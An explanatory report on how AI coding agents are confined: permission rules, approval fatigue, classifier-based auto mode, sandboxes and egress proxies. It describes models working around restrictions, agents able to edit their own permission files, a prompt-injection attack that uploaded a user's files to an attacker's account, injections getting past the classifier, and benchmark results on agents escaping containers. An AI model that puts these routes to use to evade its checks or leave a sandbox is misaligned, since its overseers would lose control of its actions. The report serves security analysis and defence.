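Developers respond by making rules cover more routes. For example, a symbolic link is a file that points to another file, so one file can have several names. Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. It applies a deny rule if either matches, and an allow rule only if both do. In Claude Cowork, the agent runs commands through a differently named tool, and a rule that denies the whole built-in shell tool also covers that one. But someone has to notice each route before closing it, and every service a user connects can add another.

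The harness also depends on developers to describe their outside tools accurately. Codex always asks the user before it calls an outside tool labeled as destructive, but this protects the user only if the tool's developer applied the label correctly.

Denying a whole tool is more reliable than trying to separate its good uses from its bad ones. For example, an agent without a shell has far fewer ways around a rule on its file tools. But it also can't run tests, so denying the shell suits an agent that reviews code better than one that writes it.

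### Who can change the rules

The harness's permission checks run outside the model, but the harness often reads its settings from ordinary files on the same machine. Anthropic describes four settings files for Claude Code, besides any that an organisation delivers from its own console. The user's and project's files normally belong to the account the agent runs under, so the agent can edit them unless something protects them.

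In Cursor, such an edit takes effect during the session because the program rereads its permission files whenever they change. Cursor suggests that users ask the agent to make the changes. A user can describe which actions they want to review, and the agent adds the instruction to the file. The user doesn't have to learn the format, but the agent then writes part of the policy that restrains it.

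Allow rules in a settings file cannot approve writes to Claude Code's own settings in advance, so in most modes these writes need approval from a person or the classifier. Bypass mode removes that protection, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues found. Codex's default sandbox makes an existing Codex settings folder inside the project read-only to the agent. These precautions guard against a behavior that Anthropic has reported in its models, which sometimes worked around restrictions to complete a task.

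Users also loosen the rules, sometimes without meaning to make a lasting change. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. OpenAI explains that when a user adds a command to Codex's allowlist, Codex saves it in the user's home folder. Codex may also propose how broad a rule should be. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that ticking a box on a single approval had changed the mode for everything. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that the box works this way and accepted that the design wasn't clear enough about consent.

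A mod, which is a plugin that runs its own code inside Claude Code, can also approve a call that a deny rule would block. Claude Code prevents this by default on machines with managed settings and in sessions that use a Team or Enterprise login.

### Settings that arrive with a project

Teams often store an agent's settings inside the project so that everyone gets the same rules. Anyone who downloads the project also gets these settings, including any hooks, which are programs. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder before it applies settings that grant the agent more power.

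Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers sent Anthropic three reports of vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code from a folder before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, a project's settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's proposed change could have triggered it. The model was not involved, so neither better training nor a better prompt would have helped.

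Anthropic fixed all three by postponing when project settings are read and run until after the user has accepted the trust prompt. It now advises developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the machine.

Claude Code currently doesn't apply a project's allow rules, or grant access to any extra folders the project specifies, until the user accepts a prompt that lists them. Deny and ask rules apply straight away, since they can only restrict the agent. A project's settings also can't start a session in auto or bypass mode. Codex similarly loads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

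Scripts and automated build systems often run agents with nobody there to answer a trust prompt, and Claude Code never shows the prompt in such runs. Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand what an unfamiliar repository may run, and provides options that leave out the project's settings or disable its hooks. In these runs, the protection that was missing in the three reports therefore depends on the user's configuration.

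### Settings that an administrator controls

In Claude Code, no other settings file or command-line option can override a deny rule in managed settings. An administrator can also turn off bypass mode and make managed settings the only settings that can define permission rules. Cursor gives a team's dashboard settings priority over local files, which then can't add entries to the allowlist.

OpenAI separates managed requirements for Codex, which users can't override, from managed defaults. Users can change the defaults during a session, but the original values return the next time Codex starts. Command rules in the requirements can forbid an action or require a prompt before it, but they can't allow an action. An administrator can therefore use them to tighten a user's rules but can't accidentally loosen them.

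Codex can download requirements that nobody on the machine can override from OpenAI's servers, and it keeps a signed copy for later use. If it has no valid copy and the download fails, it continues without those requirements. This lets programmers keep working during an outage, but an administrator who needs a control to always hold would want the opposite. Codex also accepts requirements from a file on the machine or from device-management software, which avoids depending on the download.

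Managed rules have the same weaknesses as other pattern-matching rules. A deny rule can miss a command because of how the model wrote it, even if an administrator set the rule.

### Sessions with the prompts switched off

Anthropic's August 2026 post reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, based on June data. It also reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The second figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who had switched off nearly every check with people who may have permanently approved one harmless command.

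The 25% doesn't show how many sessions were unprotected. Bypass mode is meant for containers and virtual machines, and the post doesn't separate sessions that ran there from those on an ordinary laptop. The data also predate the switch to auto mode as the default, which began in August and may have lowered the share. Even so, a quarter of sessions is too many to treat bypass mode as rare. Gusto, which adopted auto mode, told Anthropic that repeated prompts had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

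Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, and a session that started without the mode can't switch to it later. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't run in bypass mode as root unless it detects that it is inside a sandbox. Once a user accepts the warning, they normally don't see it again, and the main permission controls left in a bypass session are the deny and ask rules that someone wrote beforehand.

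### What a rule guarantees, with and without a sandbox

Without a sandbox, a permission rule guarantees that the harness won't carry out a matching call while the rule is in force, whether or not the model follows its instructions. This protection is strong when the rule denies a whole tool. It is much weaker for a rule about shell commands, because the harness applies the rule before the command starts and doesn't control what the resulting process opens or contacts.

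Anthropic notes that a sandbox beneath the permission rules sets limits that hold even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. If a deny rule misses an unusual form of a command, that command still can't reach the files and servers that the sandbox blocks. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the harness's own settings files, because a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions.

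Even with a sandbox, permission rules can require consent for an action that the sandbox permits, such as publishing to a server on its allowlist. They also govern tools that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so a sandbox setting that blocks reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool. The user needs a permission rule to keep that tool from reading the file.

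A careless allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. In Claude Code, a rule that matches a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox if the sandboxed attempt fails. A user who wrote the rule to avoid a prompt isn't told when this happens. Turning off these retries prevents it. Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox by default if the sandbox can't start, so anyone who depends on the sandbox has to change that setting too.

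## Who answers the permission request: people and classifiers

A rule that makes the harness ask permission before an action is only as reliable as the person or model that answers. The user used to answer, but Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can now send the request to a second model instead.

### How carefully people answer

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans give people more to disagree with, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop reading them.

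*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about the commands they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents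 were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, so it doesn't seem to come only from heavy users hearing about more problems and clicking through more prompts.

Reading a permission prompt doesn't always tell the user what the agent will do to their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

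### The study of 1,053 testers

To test people's attention more directly than surveys, which rely on self-reports, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

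Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than they are at work, because they had nothing to lose on a project that wasn't theirs and some may have assumed that nobody would let a paid tester do real damage. But knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. It was also studying its own product, and it published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default.

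People did much better in a smaller experiment unconnected to Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

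They answered only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, so the number and wording of prompts probably matter a great deal. But the two results measure different things. Approving a dangerous command is a mistake, whereas some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the extra help. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

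Yan also let some participants write standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When they were then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 133 times out of 199. This group's rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked to approve each action.

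### How a classifier replaces the person

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and most edits in the working folder skip the classifier, according to Anthropic's documentation. The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results.

Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It withholds the results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

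Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was given the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it caught fewer overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen design leaves out tool results, which can contain information the classifier needs. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is, because only an earlier tool result showed the owner.

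The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's March 2026 results show what each stage contributes:

| | Ordinary calls wrongly stopped (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
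|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. This spares users hundreds of needless interruptions, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues, but the blocked action still doesn't happen. An agent that keeps looking for another way to do what was blocked therefore gets more attempts than it did in March.

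Returning the decision to a person also brings back the problems of human approval. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions every time, but participants approved 142 of those 308 requests (46%).

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, considers only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of the company's own traffic. That is higher than the 97% approval rate for human users of Claude Code, which is a good reason not to judge any reviewer by its approval rate alone.

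### What the error rates show

Anthropic gave auto mode the same 1,053 commands it had shown the testers, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode is better at stopping clearly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit. It doesn't show how either would handle a command whose danger depends on the situation.

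The comparison also shows that people would have added little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

The 17% miss rate is more relevant to everyday work because it comes from real sessions in which an agent went too far. But it is based on only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed nine. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

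Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Its August results are compatible with that, since they concern people who mostly don't review actions carefully.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison benefits from using real work, but users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of task, and a model graded the harm.

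Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation.

### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic arranged two outside tests and reported them in the same August post. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

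Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even in bypass mode, where only 0.09% succeeded. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who can study the current models may do better.

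A reviewer has more attacks to stop in the comparison with Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, though, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study done independently of Anthropic, reports much worse results on a different problem. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague maintenance requests, such as clearing out old jobs when some belonged to somebody else. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions that followed. Fifty-one of the 142 were edits to files inside the project, which the harness approves without consulting the classifier. Anthropic exempts such edits because users can review and reverse them through version control, but here the files recorded the state of jobs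 and services. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it and stopped 22 of the 69 safe ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they built the test to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode has also changed since April. But the later work on this benchmark suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to one version or one company.

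### One model guarding another

A classifier and the agent it checks are often models from the same company, so they may share blind spots. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on three products with the same maintenance requests. Under the original wording, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

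Switching to a stronger model did not reliably improve the checkers, which suggests that their misses weren't simply due to a weak model. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. The starting figures differ slightly from the first test because the researchers ran the checks again. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

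The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that only the user's own files could be deleted. The checker had the same incomplete request as the agent and often made the same assumptions about what was missing. A stranger reading the request would have had the same trouble. The user would not, because the user knows whose files the request was about, but a classifier answering on the user's behalf lacks that knowledge.

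When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The checkers also blocked fewer permitted actions. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be.

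Some errors remained even with clear limits. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. It approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

An agent might also influence what the classifier reads. Removing the agent's explanations helps, but the agent still writes every tool call. Anthropic therefore instructs the classifier to judge a call by what it would do, and to consider the contents of any script the agent wrote earlier and now wants to run. Anthropic's default rules also forbid the agent from altering the session's saved transcript.

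Delegated work needs a separate check. When an agent passes work to a subagent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the agent asks for would look authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the user's request, and reviews the work again when the subagent finishes. If the second review finds a problem, the main agent only gets a warning.

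These measures address ways of misleading the classifier that Anthropic has anticipated. None of the tests by Trajectory Labs, Ji and colleagues or Yang and colleagues involved an agent trying to deceive its checker, so their figures don't apply to a deliberately misbehaving agent.

The classifier can also make mistakes because it lacks information. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a prompt injection attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes a few runs in which the agent detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it may have had no way to recognise that the agent was responding to an attack. Withholding those results protects the classifier from injected text, but it can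 also hide why an unusual action is justified.

### Keeping a sandbox underneath

Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping credentials out of their reach, and Willison endorses this advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends using auto mode in isolated environments, because the classifier may still allow risky actions. Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer complements good sandbox design but does not replace it.

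The classifier and the sandbox aren't fully independent. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no network access by default, but in auto mode the agent can list the servers that a command needs. If the classifier approves the list, the sandbox opens a connection to those servers for that one command. A mistaken approval can let data out of the sandbox, but only to the servers on the list.

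## Sandboxes: what enforces them and where they give way

A sandbox limits what a command can do even after a person, rule or classifier has approved it. How well it protects the computer depends on which component blocks forbidden actions and on what the sandboxed code still shares with the rest of the system.

### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

A process sandbox is the lightest kind. The command runs as an ordinary process on the user's computer, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces extra limits on it. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox does this with Seatbelt, a built-in framework that checks a process's requests against a set of rules. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, an open-source tool that starts the process with a restricted view of the computer's files and a separate network with no outside connection.

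A process in such a sandbox still shares the host's kernel. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but they can read almost all files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of such files, so the user has to name the ones to protect.

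A container gives a program its own files, process list and network settings. The host's kernel enforces the separation, using many of the same features as bubblewrap. The host's files are absent from the container unless someone adds them. But a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts and manages containers, can expose the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that standard containers are generally not a strong boundary on their own. The NCSC treats a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

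gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host. It is a program that does much of a kernel's work itself, so when code in the container tries to open a file, gVisor handles the request and passes only a limited set of operations to the real kernel. The container still shares the host's kernel, but code inside has to get through gVisor before it can attack it. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product. That code runs on Anthropic's servers with storage that lasts for one session, and the user's own computer isn't involved. The isolation there mainly protects Anthropic's systems and its other customers.

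A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones, isolates the virtual machine from the host. An agent that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel gains control of that machine but still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The virtual machine and the host share the physical hardware, the hypervisor, and any folders or network links set up between them. Virtual machines take longer to start than containers, so cloud companies often use stripped-down versions called microVMs. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest AI hosting companies typically rely on microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers because they are faster and more compatible. People who run agents on their own machines therefore often have weaker isolation.

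Even within a virtual machine, it matters which component enforces each restriction. Anthropic's first version of Claude Cowork had six isolation mechanisms. Four depended on the virtual machine's kernel, while the other two worked from outside it and would have held even if an agent had gained full administrative control of the virtual machine.

This ranking describes how hard each boundary is to break, not how much the agent can reach inside it. An agent in a virtual machine with access to the user's entire home folder can do more damage than one in a process sandbox that can read and write only one project.

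### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox restricts files but leaves the network open, a hijacked agent can send out anything it can read. If the sandbox restricts the network but lets commands write anywhere, the agent can alter another part of the system to regain network access. Both arguments appear in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox.

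Claude Code's default sandbox relies heavily on its network limit because sandboxed commands can read most of the computer's files. That limit is often the only thing stopping a command from sending out a private key. A user who adds a server to the allowlist to install a package also opens a possible route for sending out any readable file. Users can reduce this risk with a setting that blocks commands from reading personal files outside the project.

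Users can also turn off the file limits and keep the network limits. Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to expand its own access, since a command could then edit the settings that govern the next command. A project's settings files can't make this change, so downloading a stranger's repository can't turn off a user's file limits.

When both limits are in place, Claude Code can let sandboxed commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, but fewer prompts should help with the approval fatigue that made people's answers so unreliable.

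### How a proxy applies an allowlist

Most coding agents need some network access, for example to install packages. An egress proxy allows chosen connections and blocks the rest. In Claude Code, the proxy runs on the user's computer, outside the sandbox, and is the only thing a sandboxed command can connect to.

The command gives the proxy the name of the server it wants, and the proxy checks the name against the user's lists of allowed and denied servers. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the server's IP address. It refuses the connection if the address leads back to the user's own machine, where private services may be running. Otherwise it connects and passes data in both directions. The allowlist starts out empty, so a command that tries to reach a new server normally waits until the user or the classifier decides whether to allow it. An administrator can instead lock the list so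 that the proxy refuses every server that isn't on it.

Some programs, including many database programs, ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. These connections fail even if the server is on the allowlist, because the sandbox has no direct route out. The failure is safe, but it encourages users to exempt the program from the sandbox, and an exempt command runs with all of the user's access. Anthropic warns that an exemption for a script the agent can edit is much broader than it looks.

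Most internet traffic is encrypted, and Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt it by default, so it relies on the server name that the command supplies to decide whether to allow a connection. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could misrepresent where a connection is going and reach a server that isn't on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee have to supply a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

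A proxy that reads the traffic can also keep credentials from the agent. In an experimental Claude Code feature, sandboxed commands receive only a placeholder for a password or key, and the proxy substitutes the real value when a request goes to a server the user has chosen. The web version of Claude Code does something similar for git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing changes to code. Its sandbox holds a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real one only after checking that the agent is publishing to the permitted branch.

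This arrangement lets an agent use a credential without being able to copy it. The agent may still misuse it at the permitted server unless the proxy checks what each request does, as Anthropic's git proxy does for branches.

### Who holds the switch

In Claude Code, the harness runs outside the sandbox and determines whether to sandbox each command. If a sandboxed command fails, the model can't lift the sandbox itself, but it can request a retry without it. The permission mode determines what happens to the request. Manual mode sends it to the user, auto mode sends it to the classifier, and "don't ask" mode refuses it. In bypass mode, the command runs without anyone reviewing the request. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or one careless click by a tired user, can cause the harness to run a command outside the sandbox.

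Bypass mode also weakens the network limit, letting commands that stay in the sandbox reach any server the user hasn't explicitly denied, unless the allowlist is locked. A user who turns off permission prompts and relies on the sandbox instead may therefore leave the network almost entirely open.

A strict setting makes the harness ignore requests to retry commands outside the sandbox. While the sandbox is running, only commands that someone exempted in advance can then run outside it. If an administrator turns the setting on, or the user does so when launching Claude Code, a project's own files can no longer loosen the sandbox either. Only whoever controls those settings can then loosen it, so the agent has no one to ask for permission to leave the sandbox during the task.

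Claude Cowork began with a stricter design. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. It ran the whole agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine. The agent ran as an ordinary user and saw no sign that it was in a sandbox. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, so neither an injected instruction nor a hurried approval could create one.

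The user still chose which folders to connect and could add links to outside services. Cowork also lets users connect a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This gives some protection against the mistaken deletions that a sandbox otherwise permits inside a working folder, but an agent with write access can presumably still ruin a file's contents.

Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork had stopped working entirely when the machine failed to start. With the loop outside, Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault. Anthropic also moved out local MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to other tools on the computer. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine broke them, and some needed to work with programs on the host.

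Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs, such as shell commands and scripts. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions now also read and write files in connected folders, and fetch web pages, directly from the user's computer. The application's own permission checks, rather than the virtual machine, now limit those actions, so a flaw in those checks would matter more than it did in the original design.

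By October 2026 most Cowork sessions had moved to Anthropic's servers, where the agent loop and the code run together in a sandbox that Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and the credentials for connected services never enter it. The agent can reach files on the user's computer only through the desktop app, which limits it to connected folders and checks each call against the user's permissions. Users lose some privacy because any local file the agent opens this way goes to Anthropic's servers.

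| Design | Where the agent loop runs | Where its code runs | What the sandbox doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, sandbox on | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | A process sandbox on the same computer | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |
| Cowork, original design | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The same virtual machine | Outside services the user connects |
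| Cowork, current local sessions | The user's computer, outside the virtual machine | A virtual machine | File tools, web fetches, local MCP servers |
| Cowork, cloud sessions | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | The same sandbox | Calls to connected services and to the user's desktop app |

Other products also run the agent loop and the code in separate places. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option that keeps the loop on Anthropic's servers and runs the tools on the customer's infrastructure, under the customer's network rules.

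### How sandboxes fail

Many sandboxes fail because someone has configured them to allow too much, so the agent can get out without breaking anything. A developer may start a container with administrative privileges it doesn't need, let it write to the host's folders, or give it access to the service that controls other containers. Any of these choices can get software working, but it can also give the agent control of the host. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for use inside containers, and Anthropic warns that this mode is safe only if the outer container already provides the isolation the user needs.

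A sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. In Claude Code, hooks, local MCP servers and several helper programs run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. When Claude operates applications through the screen, it works on the real desktop, and the only check is a permission prompt for each application. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's own sandboxing tool, so that one boundary covers everything Claude Code starts.

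Software outside the sandbox can also act on files the agent wrote inside it, so Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing many of the files that other programs load or run automatically.

A channel that someone deliberately opened can allow more than they intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a related point about one of this year's incidents at testing organisations. It wrote that the agent had not escaped its sandbox, because the testers had intentionally permitted internet access.

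Finally, the enforcing software may contain a flaw. All the containers on a computer depend on the same kernel, so a single kernel flaw can defeat every container's limits. Timely updates protect against known flaws, but not against those that only an attacker has found. At Anthropic, the widely used components (hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux kernel's filter for system requests) all held, while the failures came from software Anthropic had written itself. This is partly because attackers and researchers have tested the standard components for years. But an incident record mostly reflects past attackers, and agents are getting better at finding flaws in such components.

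### The approved-domain case

The clearest example of a permitted channel allowing more than it should is an attack on Claude Cowork that sent files out through Anthropic's own service. The attacker needed to get one file into the folder the user had shared with the agent. That file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder.

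Every component worked as designed. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, and the agent was allowed to read the shared folder. The proxy allowed the request because it went to a permitted address, which was the same whether the files went to the user's account or the attacker's. Checking that the key was valid wouldn't have helped, because the key was genuine.

Anthropic's allowlist included its own address, which allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. After the attack, Anthropic stopped thinking of the list as a filter on destinations and concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant".

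Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes only requests with the session token the machine received when it started, so a request with anyone else's key fails. It also blocks some optional parts of a request that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because only there was the information available to distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. Anthropic's servers couldn't tell them apart. By Anderson's standard, a check should be out of reach of the program it restrains, but an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy running there.

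The same reasoning applies to any service where strangers can open accounts. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad address such as GitHub's can let data out, because an agent may be able to publish to somebody else's project there. To assess such an address, an operator has to know which accounts the agent can reach and whether it can upload to them. Blocking the service is safest, but it often leaves the agent unable to do its job. The git proxy in the web version of Claude Code is a workable compromise, since it lets the agent publish code but restricts where the code can go.

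Logs may not reveal such a theft. Anthropic points out that when injected text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Can agents break out of a container?

The approved-domain attack left the sandbox intact. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI and a researcher at the University of Oxford released in March 2026, tests whether agents can escape one. Marchand and colleagues built 18 tasks, each using a container with a known weakness. Four tasks involved software that manages groups of containers, eight involved the software that runs them, and six involved the kernel.

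The tests assumed a motivated attacker that could already run commands inside the container. This is a realistic starting point for agents, because operators deploy them to run commands. The agent knew that it was in a container and that its task was to escape, but not which weakness the researchers had included. It usually had administrative privileges inside the container, and nobody monitored it.

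To keep successful escapes harmless, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. An agent succeeded if it correctly submitted a short secret text stored in the virtual machine's own files, which it could read only by leaving the container. The benchmark doesn't test escape from the virtual machine itself.

The first results are now out of date, but they show how quickly the ability grew. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The large models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes that an expert could exploit in less than half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time. No model solved the hardest tasks, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates would take an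 experienced professional one to two hours.

Many of these runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker can afford many attempts. Success rates also rose steadily as the researchers let the models use more compute. The scores depend partly on whether the models keep working on the task. GPT-5.2 had a 27% success rate, lower than the older GPT-5's, but it gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, so its score may not reflect what it could do if it kept trying.

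The researchers updated the paper within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped at least once in five attempts at each of the 18 tasks. The researchers had also given the newer models a budget 40 times larger, so the improvement doesn't come from the models alone. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the sandbox stopped responding after the agent damaged it while trying to escape. A crash like that would probably attract attention in a real deployment, but it doesn't show that the container was secure.

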